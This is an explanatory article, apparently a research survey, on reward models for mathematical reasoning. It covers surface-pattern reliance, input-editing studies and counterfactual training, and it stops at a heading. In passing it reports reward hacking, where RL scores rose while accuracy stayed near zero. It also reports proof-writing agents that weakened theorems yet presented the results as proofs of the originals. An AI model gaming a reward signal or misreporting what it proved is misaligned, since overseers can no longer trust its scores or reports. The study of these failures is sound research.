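# Counterfactual and causal training objectives for reward models, and whether they reduce reliance on surface patterns

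## Reward models, surface patterns and counterfactual variants

A reward model is a neural network that takes a prompt and a language model's answer to it, and outputs a single number as the answer's score. A higher score should mean a better answer. Developers usually build a reward model by adding a small layer on top of a language model to convert its internal state at the end of the text into the score, as the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes.

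A reward model for mathematics should give high scores to solutions with valid reasoning, where every step follows from the problem and the steps before it. It can instead learn to reward surface patterns, which are features such as length, neat formatting and familiar phrases that occur with good answers in the training data but don't make them good. Several research groups have tried to reduce this reliance on surface patterns with counterfactual variants, which are copies of a problem or an answer with one chosen thing changed and the rest kept the same as far as possible.

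Some training does not need a reward model. In mathematics and coding, a program can often compare the final answer with a known solution. For open-ended tasks, developers can have a language model grade an answer against a rubric, which is a list of explicit criteria. *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) describes both options alongside human feedback. However, comparing answers works only when a solution is already known, and it does not check the reasoning behind the answer.

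### What the scores are for

The simplest way to use a reward model is best-of-N, where you sample N answers to a prompt, score them all and keep the one with the highest score. Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues (2021), in *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems*, did this with 100 sampled solutions per problem on GSM8K, their dataset of 8,500 grade-school math word problems. It improved on ordinary fine-tuning by about as much as making the model thirty times larger would have. With their 6-billion-parameter models, accuracy rose up to about 400 samples per problem and then fell, which they attributed to the search finding wrong solutions that the reward model scored highly.

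In reinforcement learning the scores change the language model itself. The model writes answers, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm adjusts the weights so that high-scoring answers become more likely. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, write the usual objective as

maximise E[ r(x, y) ] − β · KL( π ‖ π_ref )

Here x is a prompt, y is an answer that the model writes, r(x, y) is its score, and E is the average over prompts and answers. π is the model being trained, and π_ref is a copy of it from before training. KL (the Kullback–Leibler divergence) measures how far π's probabilities have drifted from those of π_ref, and β sets how heavily that drift is penalized. The penalty keeps the model close to the kind of answer on which the reward model is accurate. Errors in the score probably matter more in this kind of training than in best-of-N,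 which only picks among answers the language model already writes.

### Outcome and process reward models

In a small word problem, a shop sells pens at $5 each, and a customer buys 12 and gets $2 off the total. Finding what the customer pays takes two steps: 12 × $5 = $60, then $60 − $2 = $58.

An outcome reward model gives one score to the whole solution, and its training labels normally come from the final answer alone. Cobbe and colleagues labelled their data this way and noted that some solutions reach the right answer through flawed reasoning but are still labelled correct. A solution to the pens problem that ran "12 × 5 = 62, 62 − 4 = 58" would get the same label as the sound one, though both its steps are wrong. Many outcome models produce a probability after every word or word fragment, then combine these into a single score by averaging or a similar rule. In the GSM8K experiments,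 the version with running predictions ended up better than the version with one prediction at the end. But each running prediction is still trained on the final-answer label, so the training data don't show where a solution went wrong.

A process reward model scores each step, given the problem and the earlier steps, so its training data must mark steps as right or wrong. In *A Survey of Process Reward Models*, Zheng, Zhu and colleagues (2025) describe sources of these labels, from human annotators, who checked the steps in an early dataset called PRM800K, to automatic methods such as formal verification tools and tree searches for the first error. The first error is the earliest step that does not follow from what comes before it. To rank whole solutions, developers combine the step scores, for instance by taking the mean, the score of the last step, or the minimum, which gives the whole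 solution a low score if any one step scores low.

Step labels tell the model more, but they don't guarantee that it checks the steps. Wrong steps can have a typical look too.

### Cross-entropy and Bradley-Terry

Where the data consist of answers marked correct or incorrect, the standard loss is binary cross-entropy. Xu, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Models Identify Consistency, Not Causality*, give it for outcome models; for one example it reads

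L = −[ z · log r(x, y) + (1 − z) · log(1 − r(x, y)) ]

The label z is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for an incorrect one. The score r(x, y) represents the probability that answer y to problem x is correct. For each example, the label makes one of the two terms zero. If the model gives a correct answer a score of 0.9, the loss is −log 0.9, or about 0.11, compared with about 2.30 for a score of 0.1. Training lowers the average loss over all examples. A process reward model with right/wrong labels uses the same expression for each step, replacing z with the step's label and r(x, y) with the probability that the step is valid.

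Human feedback usually comes as comparisons: of two answers to the same prompt, an annotator picks the better. The standard treatment is the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical model of paired contests. Call the preferred answer y_c, the rejected one y_r. The probability of that preference is

P(y_c beats y_r | x) = σ( r(x, y_c) − r(x, y_r) ), where σ(t) = 1 / (1 + e^(−t))

and the loss is its negative logarithm:

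L = −log σ( r(x, y_c) − r(x, y_r) )

Now r can be any real number. The function σ converts the difference between the two scores, called the margin, into a probability. A margin of 0 gives a probability of 0.5 and a loss of 0.69. A margin of 2 in favour of the preferred answer gives a probability of 0.88 and a loss of 0.13. If the margin favours the other answer by 2, the loss is 2.13.

*Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (Sun, Shen and Ton, 2024) gives one set of assumptions that leads to this formula. It assumes that each answer has a fixed true quality, that each annotator adds a personal bias, and that the difference between the biases on two answers follows a logistic distribution. Under these assumptions, annotators disagree mostly about pairs of answers that are close in quality.

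The loss depends on the scores only through their difference, and both scores belong to the same prompt. Suppose someone adds to every score an amount f(x) that depends on the prompt and on nothing else:

[ r(x, y_c) + f(x) ] − [ r(x, y_r) + f(x) ] = r(x, y_c) − r(x, y_r)

The added amount cancels, so no number of such comparisons can reveal it. Rafailov and colleagues show that the shifted scores also lead to the same best model under the reinforcement learning objective above. The shift is therefore harmless when picking among answers to one prompt, but it means the score has no fixed zero. As *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) points out, the loss specifies only which of two answers should score higher, not whether either is good in absolute terms.

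This matters when the problem changes. If the pens problem is altered so that the right answer is $73, the $58 solution should score lower. Cross-entropy training directly teaches the model to lower the score, because the solution's label changes from 1 to 0. An ordinary Bradley-Terry pair can't include this comparison, even when pairs are built from correct and incorrect solutions, because the same answer would have to appear under two different prompts. Sun and colleagues argue that the theory doesn't require both answers to share a prompt and that comparisons across prompts can even help, but pairs usually share one in practice.

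### How a surface pattern gets in

In a typical preference dataset, each answer appears in only one comparison, so N answers come with N/2 comparisons. Sun and colleagues contrast this with public chatbot rankings, where 130 models were compared more than 1.7 million times, enough to give each model its own rating. A reward model has too few comparisons per answer for that, so it has to predict an answer's score from features that many other answers share. Length and layout are among the easiest of these to compute. Whether the second step of a solution follows from the first is also a feature, but it is harder to compute.

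*Patterning in Practice* (Wang, Donoway and Murfet, 2026) cites a count across open preference datasets in which the longer answer was preferred in 56 to 63 per cent of pairs. At 60 per cent, a model whose only input is which answer is longer minimises its average loss by giving the longer one a margin of log(0.6/0.4), about 0.41, which lowers the loss from 0.693 to 0.673. The improvement is small, but training will still push the model towards it. Length would add nothing if the labels followed validity alone and the model could check validity perfectly. Neither condition holds in practice, so the model relies partly on length to predict the labels.

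The effect can be large enough to make a reward model prefer a wrong answer to a right one. RM-Bench, a benchmark for reward models, pairs a right answer with a wrong one and varies the style of each, from short and plain to long with headings and lists. Wang and colleagues trained a 9-billion-parameter reward model on a standard preference dataset and tested it on RM-Bench. The model picked the right answer in 87.6 per cent of pairs when the right answer had the richer style, in 70.6 per cent when the styles matched, and in 42.4 per cent, which is below chance, when the wrong answer had the richer style.

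Ordinary held-out tests can completely miss a reward model's reliance on surface patterns, because the test pairs come from the same source as the training pairs and contain the same correlations. Tien, He and colleagues (2022) demonstrated this with simulated robots in *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*. One robot had to bring a spoon to a patient's mouth. In nearly all the training examples the spoon approached from the front, so the signed distance to the mouth (which keeps falling once the spoon has passed the mouth) predicted the preferences about as well as the true distance. The learned reward agreed with 97.6 per cent of unseen preferences, but a robot trained on it moved the spoon towards the back of the patient's head and succeeded in 60 per cent of attempts, against 99 per cent for a robot trained on the true reward. The learned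 reward also rated the bad behaviour above the good. A robot arm with a handful of input variables is far simpler than a language model, but the mechanism is not specific to robots.

Early work in mathematics also hinted at a reliance on surface patterns. Cobbe and colleagues found that a scorer much smaller than the language model it was checking still worked well, and suspected that it relied on "relatively coarse heuristics". Xu and colleagues later reported that the scores of several reward models change little when the problem statement is missing.

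### What an intervention adds

If long answers are usually better, a reward model could score them highly for their length or for their quality, and more data of the same kind will not show which. Researchers can separate the two explanations with an intervention, in which they lengthen an answer without changing its claims and score it again. If the rewriting changes nothing else, any change in the score comes from the length. But a language model usually does the rewriting, and it may change more than the length.

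Stolfo, Jin and colleagues (2022) applied causal analysis to math word problems in *A Causal Framework to Quantify the Robustness of Mathematical Reasoning*. They split each problem into its numbers, its arithmetic operations and its wording. The numbers and operations determine the correct result, so the wording should affect the answer only through the operations it expresses. They then changed the numbers, sometimes in a way that changed the correct result and sometimes in a way that preserved it. A model that calculates should change its answer when the correct result changes and keep it otherwise.

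This yields two goals for reward models. The score should move in the right direction when validity or quality changes (sensitivity) and stay the same when only surface patterns change (invariance). In *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics*, Srivastava, Singh and colleagues (2025) derive the same two goals from a causal graph of answer quality.

A reward model can be invariant to surface changes without being sensitive to errors, or sensitive to errors without being invariant. A model that gives every solution a 0 is perfectly invariant but can't detect errors. A model that gives 2 points for a valid solution and 3 points for a bulleted list is fully sensitive, because an error in the reasoning lowers the score by 2 in any layout. Yet it gives a wrong solution with bullets 3 points and a correct one in plain prose only 2. Removing the bonus for bullets would fix every such case and improve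 the model's results on the hardest RM-Bench pairs, without making it any better at finding errors.

Real models also show this split. Among the language models without instruction tuning that Stolfo and colleagues tested, larger ones responded more strongly to changes in the correct result but were not necessarily more stable when that result stayed the same. These models were solving the problems themselves, so the finding applies to reward models only by analogy.

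### The pens problem and its variants

The pens problem can illustrate each kind of change in a few words. In the table, "original solution" refers to the solution with the steps 12 × 5 = 60 and 60 − 2 = 58.

| Version | What changes | Correct price | Original solution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | nothing | $58 | valid |
| Numerical perturbation | 15 pens in place of 12 | 15 × 5 − 2 = $73 | wrong from the first step |
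| Altered dependency | $2 off each pen, same numbers | 12 × (5 − 2) = $36 | wrong from the second step |
| Presentation change | the solution's wording; the problem stays | $58 | valid, and so is the reworded one |

The reworded solution might read, "At $5 apiece, 12 pens come to $60. The discount takes off $2 once, which leaves $58." It should score the same as the terse version. Under the other two changes, the original solution should lose points, and a process reward model should deduct them at different steps. If there are 15 pens, the first error is multiplying 12 × 5. If the discount is $2 per pen, 12 × 5 = 60 is still the correct full price, and the first error is subtracting $2 only once.

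One of the two altered problems is also easier to handle with a shortcut than the other. A scorer that only checks whether every number in the problem appears in the solution correctly marks down the old solution to the 15-pen problem, because that solution contains no 15. It also correctly accepts the reworded solution. But in the problem with $2 off each pen, it wrongly gives the $58 solution full marks, because 12, 5 and 2 all appear in it.

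## What reward models do when the problem is removed or altered

One way to test whether a reward model uses the problem is to delete the problem and score the solution again. Xu and colleagues tried this, along with several other edits, on four open reward models for mathematics. Two are process reward models from the Skywork-o1 series, with 1.5 billion and 7 billion parameters. The other two are 8-billion-parameter models from the Llama 3.1 family, one an outcome reward model and the other a process reward model. For the process models, they used the last step's score as the score of the whole solution.

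The problems came from GSM8K and four harder collections: MATH500, OlympiadBench, Minerva Math and an English version of questions from China's university entrance exam. For the main comparison, a language model wrote 32 solutions to each problem. The researchers scored each solution as it stood, then scored it again after each of these edits:

- removing the problem, so that only the solution remains
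- swapping the problem for a different one
- replacing the numbers in the problem with random ones
- cutting the first half of the solution's steps
- cutting the last half of the steps
- cutting all the steps, so that only the final answer remains

Xu and colleagues measured the effect of an edit as |r − r*|, where r is the original score and r* is the score after the edit, and reported it for the smallest Skywork model. Removing the problem changed the scores least. Leaving only the final answer changed them most, particularly on MATH500 and OlympiadBench. Among the edits to the problem, changing the numbers had the largest effect, and swapping the problem had a moderate effect. They concluded that reward models assess whether a solution is consistent without verifying that it solves the problem, and they suggested counterfactual training as one remedy.

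### Choosing solutions without the problem

A solution's score can change without changing which solution ranks highest, so Xu and colleagues also ran best-of-N with edited inputs. The table gives the average accuracy over GSM8K, MATH500, OlympiadBench and Minerva Math. Qwen2.5-Math, a 7-billion-parameter math model, generated the solutions for the Skywork reward models, while the much weaker 1-billion-parameter Llama 3.2 generated those for the Llama reward models. The last column is the accuracy lost by removing the problem, divided by the accuracy gained from normal selection.

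| Reward model | N | No selection | Normal selection | Problem removed | Problem swapped | Share of gain lost without the problem |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork 1.5B | 16 | 64.4 | 66.5 | 66.1 | 65.4 | about 19% |
| Skywork 7B | 16 | 64.4 | 67.4 | 67.2 | 64.7 | about 7% |
| Llama outcome model | 8 | 24.8 | 35.2 | 32.2 | 24.0 | about 29% |
| Llama process model | 8 | 24.8 | 33.0 | 31.1 | 23.2 | about 23% |

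The Skywork percentages are rough because selection adds only two or three points. Qwen2.5-Math solves 95.7 per cent of GSM8K without selection. On MATH500, removing the problem raised the smaller Skywork model's result from 85.4 to 86.0, a difference of three problems out of 500. The Llama outcome model gives a better measurement, since selection with it adds 10.4 points and removing the problem reduces that gain by 3.0.

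Even so, all four models kept more than 70 per cent of the gain without the problem. The ranking of solutions was also fairly stable. On MATH500 and OlympiadBench, removing the problem changed the smaller Skywork model's ranking less than any other edit in that comparison.

By contrast, the results for swapped problems suggest that the Llama reward models do use the problem. When the solutions were paired with a different problem, selecting with these models was no better than no selection. The swap would have done no harm if the models ignored the problem. A model that checks validity perfectly would also behave this way, because none of the candidates solves the swapped problem, so all of them should get low scores and the choice among them should be close to random. By that standard, the smaller Skywork model did worse than the Llama models, because it kept about half of its small gain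 with the wrong problem in place.

Xu and colleagues interpret the large effect of cutting steps as a sign that reward models rely on learned patterns of complete solutions. Part of the effect has a more ordinary explanation. Skywork's process models estimate the chance that a solution will succeed, and a solution with its last half cut ends partway through, when success is less certain. With the last half cut, best-of-16 selection gave 64.6 with the smaller Skywork model and 64.5 with the larger, almost the same as no selection. The paper's text describes swapped problems as the most damaging edit for both Skywork models, but in its results for N = 16, cutting the last steps was slightly worse. For the Llama models, swapping was by far the worst.

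### Which way the scores move

The measure |r − r*| gives the size of a score change but not its direction. If changing the numbers in a problem lowers a valid solution's score from 0.9 to 0.1, the measure is 0.8. It is also 0.8 if the change raises an invalid solution's score from 0.1 to 0.9, though only the fall is the right response. Xu and colleagues tested changed numbers on one reward model, using only this measure, and did not run best-of-N with them. Their result shows that the numbers in the problem affect the score, but not whether the score falls when it should.

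*Reward Under Attack* (Tiwari, Tomar and colleagues, 2026) used GPT-4o to edit problems and solutions from ProcessBench, a collection of math solutions in which people have marked the first error. In one example, the original problem says that Jeff lives 3 miles from work and makes the trip 5 times a week. The edited problem changes this to 8 miles and 7 times a week, but the solution still begins with Jeff walking 3 miles. GPT-4o also checked that the edits worked as intended, and the researchers manually reviewed cases where the score moved by more than 0.5.

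They tested the 7-billion-parameter Skywork model and Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B, a process reward model of the same size. Skywork's score for a solution was again the score of its last step. Qwen's was the score of its lowest step, because Qwen's training task is to find the first error. The mean changes in score were:

| Edit | Qwen | Skywork |
|---|---|---|
| Numbers in the problem changed | −0.85 | −0.45 |
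| Problem swapped for an unrelated one | −0.32 | −0.20 |
| Problem removed | −0.07 | −0.20 |
| Unfounded assumption added to a step | −0.78 | −0.15 |
| Steps reworded, lengthened, shortened or reordered internally | −0.01 to −0.03 | −0.02 to −0.04 |

The last row is evidence of invariance, at least to the mild rewording that GPT-4o produced. Both models gave nearly the same score when only the wording changed. One of the longer versions expands "Divide both sides by 4" by adding that the aim is to solve for x. Other process reward models are less stable. In *EST-PRM*, Shihab, Afrin and colleagues (2026) ran five of them on 4,687 solutions with edits to position and expressed confidence. The position edits inflated the scores of one model, Math-Shepherd, in about 33 per cent of cases and lowered their correlation with correctness by 0.15.

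The other rows measure sensitivity. The first is hard to reconcile with Tiwari and colleagues' conclusion that these models are "fluency detectors". That test changes the numbers in the problem but keeps the solution word for word the same, so the solution's fluency can't have changed, yet Qwen's score fell by 0.85 on average. Tiwari and colleagues also base their conclusion on reinforcement learning runs in which scores rose while accuracy stayed near zero, but the edits alone don't support it.

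The paper contradicts itself about swapped problems. According to the main text, swapping the problem reliably lowers Skywork's scores, mostly by around 0.8, and leaves Qwen's largely unchanged. But the appendix table, the source of the numbers above, shows a larger mean drop for Qwen. Skywork's mean change in the table is −0.20 with a standard deviation of 0.25, so at most about 15 per cent of solutions could have lost 0.8 or more. The table also lists exactly the same mean and standard deviation for Skywork on swapped and removed problems, which might be a coincidence or a copying mistake. It is safer not to rely on either version of the comparison until someone reruns the test.

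The gap between −0.78 and −0.15 in the row about unfounded assumptions could come mostly from a difference in what the two scores mean. In the paper's example, the words "Assuming that a and b are both greater than 20" are added to a step in a remainder calculation, and the rest is unchanged. Nothing in the problem justifies the assumption, so the step is invalid, but the final answer may still be right. Skywork's score estimates the chance of success at the last step, so it would not necessarily fall much, whereas Qwen's score is that of the worst step.

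### Matching numbers or checking the solution

These tests rule out the simplest version of "consistency, not causality", in which the reward model's score depends only on the solution. The scores changed even though the solutions stayed the same, and for valid solutions they moved in the right direction.

These results don't show that the reward models check whether the solution follows from the problem. A model could get the same results by checking only whether the problem's numbers appear in the solution, the shortcut from the pens problem. When the new numbers are random, as in Xu and colleagues' test, the old solution nearly always fails that check.

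A result in both studies suggests that the models look for local contradictions. In Tiwari and colleagues' table, Qwen's score fell by 0.85 when the numbers in the problem changed, but by only 0.32 when the whole problem did. Xu and colleagues found the same order with the small Skywork model, though without the direction of the change. A model that checks validity should penalize a solution to an unrelated problem at least as much as one with outdated numbers, since it is at least as wrong. Perhaps the smaller penalty arises because "8 miles" in the problem contradicts "3 miles" in the solution, while a problem about the length of a rope contains nothing that contradicts the 3 miles.

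Removing the problem is a weaker test than it looks, because solutions in mathematics tend to restate their problems. The reworded solution to the pens problem gives the price, the number of pens and the single $2 discount. A careful human grader who saw only this text could reconstruct the problem, check the steps and give full marks. The grader would be wrong only when the solution was based on a misreading of the problem. For example, the arithmetic in "5 − 2 = 3, 12 × 3 = 36" is correct, and a grader without the problem couldn't tell that the discount applied to the total and not to each pen. Even an ideal scorer would therefore keep much of its gain without the problem, losing the part that comes from catching misreadings. A loss of 19 or 29 per cent might be what such a scorer would show, or it might be far too small. Finding out would require counting the wrong solutions in the sample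 that were based on misreadings, and Xu and colleagues didn't break their errors down this way.

An altered dependency would separate the explanations because this edit changes how the quantities relate but keeps the numbers the same. The table shows how three imaginary scorers would judge the $58 solution to the pens problem. The number matcher uses the shortcut just described.

| Edit to the pens problem | Scorer that uses only the solution | Number matcher | Scorer that checks validity |
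|---|---|---|---|
| Problem removed | no change | no change | little change, since the solution restates the problem |
| Unrelated problem | no change | falls | falls |
| 15 pens instead of 12 | no change | falls | falls |
| $2 off each pen, same numbers | no change | no change | falls |
| "A dozen pens" instead of "12 pens" | no change | falls | no change |

The last two columns are practically the same in the first three rows, which correspond to the edits in the studies by Xu and colleagues and Tiwari and colleagues. They differ only in the last two rows, whose edits neither study tested. The last row is a useful control because a cruder scorer that lowers its score after any edit to the problem would pass the second-to-last row.

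A stricter version scores the $58 solution and the $36 solution on two problems, one where the shop takes $2 off the total and one where it takes $2 off each pen. The $58 solution should win on the first problem and the $36 solution on the second. Both solutions contain 12, 5 and 2, so matching numbers doesn't help, and a model that always prefers the same solution can be right only once. *RMGAP* (2026) applies this design to general preferences. A language model writes a separate prompt for each of several answers, so that each prompt favours a different answer. A reward model that ignored the prompt would pick the same answer every time. But the prompts differ in the kind of treatment they call for, so a good result would not show that a model detects invalid reasoning.

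### Wrong prompts outside mathematics

If removing the problem does so little in mathematics because answers restate it, removal should do more damage where answers don't repeat what the prompt asked, as in general chat. In *Poolwise*, Modrzejewski and Radzikowski (2026) tested six reward models with 7 to 8 billion parameters on HelpSteer2, a dataset of everyday requests, each with two answers rated by humans for helpfulness. The models scored each answer under its own prompt and under four prompts picked at random.

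They measure each model's drop in score in standard deviations of its original scores, because the models use different scales. These drops can't be compared with Tiwari and colleagues' drop of 0.32, which is in raw points. The average drop ranged from 1.09 standard deviations for Tulu 3, a reward model trained on pairwise preferences, to 3.65 for ArmoRM, which learned from ratings. In 88 to 99 per cent of cases, the answer scored higher with its own prompt than with any of the four wrong ones, compared with 20 per cent expected by chance. Rewording the prompt moved the scores by only 0.12 to 0.23 standard deviations.

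Two controls make this result more convincing. Wrong prompts of about the same length as the original gave almost the same drops, so prompt length isn't the cause. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski also replaced every answer with one stock reply thanking the user for the question. With that reply, the original prompt beat the random ones only about 20 per cent of the time, as chance predicts. The drops must therefore come from the match between the prompt and the particular answer.

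They also tested whether the scores still separated better answers from worse ones when a fixed instruction, such as "Please respond.", replaced every prompt. On the earlier HelpSteer dataset, which has four answers per prompt, the relation between score and rating among answers to the same prompt vanished or turned slightly negative for three of the six models. The other three kept 31 to 44 per cent of it. On HelpSteer2, the six models kept 13 to 77 per cent. Most of these losses exceed the 7 to 29 per cent lost in mathematics. That fits the idea about restated problems, although a slope between scores and ratings differs from a gain in best-of-N, and the two studies used different reward models.

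Unrelated prompts are easy to tell from the original by topic alone, but similar prompts are harder. With three prompts that asked for something else on a related task, scores dropped by 1.08 to 2.55 standard deviations. With a narrower sub-question of the original prompt, they dropped by 0.70 to 1.29, about a quarter to a half of the drop for an unrelated prompt on the same data. Only 69 to 79 per cent of answers scored higher with the original prompt than with the sub-question. Some of this overlap is reasonable, because an answer to a full question usually covers the smaller question too.

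The "Focus" subset of *RewardBench 2* (2025), a benchmark for reward models, comes closer to the case of a misread problem. A language model slightly rewrites a person's prompt and produces answers to the rewritten version, which then count as wrong answers to the original. According to Modrzejewski and Radzikowski, ArmoRM was right on 73 per cent of this subset and Tulu 3 on 51 per cent, while three others reached 94 to 97 per cent. ArmoRM had the largest drop of all for random prompts, so a model that reacts strongly to a completely wrong prompt may still miss a nearly right one. Nor does a high score on Focus prove that a model checks mathematics. Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B was right on 96 per cent of Focus but 76 per cent of the benchmark's math subset.

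These results can depend heavily on whether the input includes the special marker that chat models put at the end of an answer, because many reward models compute the score at that point. When Modrzejewski and Radzikowski left it out, the drop in score for random prompts shrank from 3.16 standard deviations to 0.51 for Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B, and from 3.25 to 0.28 for another model, URM. Someone who omitted the marker by mistake could easily conclude that the models ignore the prompt. Any test that removes or replaces problems should therefore check that the rest of the input matches the training format.

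The same paper has some evidence on where the sensitivity to prompts comes from. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski trained small reward models on the same HelpSteer2 pairs with different losses. With the Bradley-Terry loss, a 1.7-billion-parameter model's score fell by 2.00 standard deviations when answers were paired with random prompts. With regression, which trains the model to predict each answer's rating directly, the score fell by 2.75. The models learned to penalize unrelated prompts even though no training pair put an answer under the wrong prompt. These results don't establish whether the models would also learn to penalize a changed relation between the same numbers, which is probably harder because the topic stays the same.

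### Judges that write out their reasons

Developers can use a general language model as a judge instead of a reward model. A judge that writes out its reasoning could in principle solve the problem itself and compare its answer with the one it is grading, which would make number matching unnecessary. There is limited evidence on whether judges do this.

Modrzejewski and Radzikowski also tested three open judges on HelpSteer. Random prompts lowered the scores these judges gave by 2.06 to 2.92 standard deviations, within the range for the reward models, and the judges scored responses higher with the right prompt in 86 to 96 per cent of cases. But they gave only a rating, without reasoning first. Two newer closed models in the study, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Claude Haiku 5.5, also gave only a rating, and their replies were limited to eight tokens (words or word fragments). The study reports no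 wrong-prompt penalty for those two.

Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak (2026), in *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot*, studied judges that list the errors they find. In one experiment, a language model revised its work using reports from a judge that had not seen the task. On tasks with explicit instructions, such as limits on format, the share of instructions satisfied fell from 84 to 70 per cent. When the model was asked to revise without a report, the share was 87 per cent. On arithmetic problems from GSM8K, any loss from hiding the problem was within noise. This difference would be expected if arithmetic solutions show what problem they are solving, since an answer that ignores a word limit does not show that there was one.

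In another experiment, Kumar and colleagues varied four inputs to the judge separately. Showing it the question neither helped it find errors nor reduced false alarms, but showing it the source text raised the share of errors it found by 32 percentage points. This resembles Xu and colleagues' finding but may have a different explanation, because the answers had to be consistent with the source text, and a judge could catch contradictions with that text without knowing what the user had asked.

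Written reasoning can also fail to explain the verdict. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) compared judges' critiques with human ones on pairs of answers to general requests. Gemini 2.5 Pro picked the right answer but gave a flawed critique 26 per cent of the time, compared with 34 per cent for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 44 per cent for RM-R1, a 7-billion-parameter model trained to reason before judging. Another instance of Gemini 2.5 Pro decided which critiques were flawed by their similarity to the human ones, so some may have been sound but made a different point. When the same study had models solve math problems, a right answer with a flawed solution was extremely rare. But a judge that can solve the pens problem may still not do so before it scores someone else's solution. Scoring the $58 solution with $2 off each pen would test this directly, but none of these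 studies of judges includes such an edit.

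## Training on altered problems: changed numbers and changed dependencies

Xu and colleagues list "Causality-Augmented Training" among the directions for future work at the end of their study of edited inputs. Their one-sentence proposal suggests training reward models on counterfactual reasoning tasks, so that the models learn causal dependencies and stop relying only on surface patterns. The paper gives no algorithm, loss, dataset or experiment for this.

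For a model that only outputs scores, a "counterfactual reasoning task" most naturally means a training example where the problem has changed and the old solution's score has to change with it. The phrase could also mean a what-if question for the model to answer. No published study appears to have trained a reward model on altered math problems in this way, so arguments about the method have to rely mostly on analysis of the loss functions.

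Training on altered problems could teach reward models to check that a proof addresses the problem it was given. *QED* (2026), which describes a system of language-model agents for writing proofs, reports that models sometimes changed a quantifier, strengthened an assumption or proved only a special case, then presented the result as a proof of the original theorem. Every line of such a proof can be correct, so a reward model that barely uses the problem has little basis for marking it down.

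### Building the altered problems

Writing a problem as a small program first makes it easier to alter reliably. The program for the pens problem is n × p − d, where n is the number of pens, p is the price of one pen and d is the discount. With n = 12, p = 5 and d = 2, it returns 58. Changing n to 15 gives a numerical perturbation with the answer 73. Keeping the original values but changing the program to n × (p − d) gives an altered dependency with the answer 36.

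In *GSM-Symbolic*, Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues (2024) wrote templates of this kind for 100 GSM8K problems and generated 50 versions of each. A template lists the variables, their allowed values, and conditions such as divisibility, which keeps the answer a whole number. Automated checks confirmed that none of the original values remained in the template and that putting them back gave the original answer. The researchers also read ten samples per template and reviewed any question that fewer than two of their models answered correctly.

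Barker, Lakha and colleagues (2026) automated the process in *Testing LLM Arithmetic Reasoning Generalization with Automatic Numeric-Remapping Attacks*. Their software extracts a program from each problem, chooses new numbers within constraints and recomputes the answer. A language model plans the edits to the text, and ordinary code carries them out.

Changing a relation is harder to automate. Barker and colleagues list "relation substitution" as a separate kind of change and rate its difficulty as medium to high, but they don't implement it. One of their examples changes "half" to "third", which alters how two quantities relate but also replaces 1/2 with 1/3, so a scorer could still detect the change from the new number. Moving the discount from the total to each pen changes the relation without introducing a new number.

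Other generators come closer to this. The math problems in *Executable Counterfactuals* (2025) start as graphs of quantities and operations, which the researchers then put into words. They vary a hidden quantity in each graph to confirm that the final answer depends on it. *Better Think Thrice* (2026) uses problems from the RE-IMAGINE framework, which can insert a conditional statement that changes the reasoning a problem needs. *CROP* (2026), which trains one language model on guidance from another, instead prompts a model to write two versions of each problem directly. One is a paraphrase with the same answer, and the other changes exactly one explicit condition.

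The altered problem must then be checked to make sure that it is solvable and that its answer has changed. Taking $6 off each $5 pen fails the first check, because the shop would owe the customer $12. Swapping the 12 and the 5 in the original problem, so that the customer buys 5 pens at $12 each, fails the second, because the total is still $58. The old steps are also still correct, so marking the old solution wrong would teach the model to reject valid reasoning.

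One easy check is to have a strong model solve every version. *Large Reasoning Models Are (Not Yet) Multilingual Latent Reasoners* (2026) did this with Gemini 2.5 Flash, whose answers to the reworded problems matched its original answers, often at rates above 95 per cent. Formal checks are stricter where they exist. In *Verifier-Backed Hard Problem Generation for Mathematical Reasoning*, Lai, Feng and colleagues (2026) had a language model invent integrals with their solutions, then used the algebra program SymPy to differentiate each solution and compare the result with the function being integrated. After training on the problems that passed, a model solved 51.0 per cent of a set of competition integrals on the first try, up from 28.8 per cent. An earlier method without an independent check reached 30.5 per cent. The methods differ in other ways too, but invalid problems probably explain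 part of that gap.

Each problem also needs a valid solution. A template that includes the solution steps can produce one automatically when the numbers are filled in. Language models write more varied solutions, but checking only the final answer will let through some with invalid steps.

### Crossing problems and solutions

The original problem x has solution y, and the altered problem x′ has solution y′. Each solution is correct for its own problem and wrong for the other.

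| | y: 12 × 5 = 60, 60 − 2 = 58 | y′: 15 × 5 = 75, 75 − 2 = 73 |
|---|---|---|
| x: 12 pens | right | wrong |
| x′: 15 pens | wrong | right |

With the Bradley-Terry loss, training compares the two solutions under each problem. The loss for both comparisons together is

L = −log σ( r(x, y) − r(x, y′) ) − log σ( r(x′, y′) − r(x′, y) )

Suppose the reward model ignores the problem. Then y has the same score in both rows of the table, and so does y′. If d is the score of y minus the score of y′, the margin in favour of the right solution is d under x and −d under x′. The loss becomes

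L = −log σ(d) − log σ(−d) = log(2 + e^d + e^(−d)) ≥ 2 log 2

The total loss is lowest at d = 0, when the model gives both solutions the same score, and its value there is 2 log 2, or about 1.39. Any preference between the solutions raises it. With d = 2, for example, the loss is 0.13 on the comparison the model gets right and 2.13 on the one it gets wrong. Such a model can rank at most one of the two comparisons correctly.

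The same limit applies to any score of the form f(x) + g(y), which judges the problem x and the solution y separately, because f(x) cancels within each comparison. A model can do better than chance only if its score depends on how the solution relates to the problem.

The main advantage of crossing is that length, layout and tone can't help the model judge these pairs, because they depend only on the solution. Nobody has to list such surface patterns in advance. However, crossing doesn't remove a preference for long answers that the model learned from other data.

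Cross-entropy gives the same result with four labelled examples, one for each cell of the table. A model that ignores the problem must give y the same probability p of being correct under both x and x′, although its label is 1 under x and 0 under x′. The total loss on those two examples is −log p − log(1 − p), which is also at least 2 log 2, reached at p = 0.5. The same bound holds for y′, so the average loss over all four examples can't fall below log 2, or about 0.69.

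Cross-entropy also puts the scores for both problems on one scale, which Bradley-Terry comparisons within each problem don't do. Bradley-Terry training would link the two scales if it also compared each solution under both problems, with r(x, y) above r(x′, y) and r(x′, y′) above r(x, y′).

### Why both directions matter

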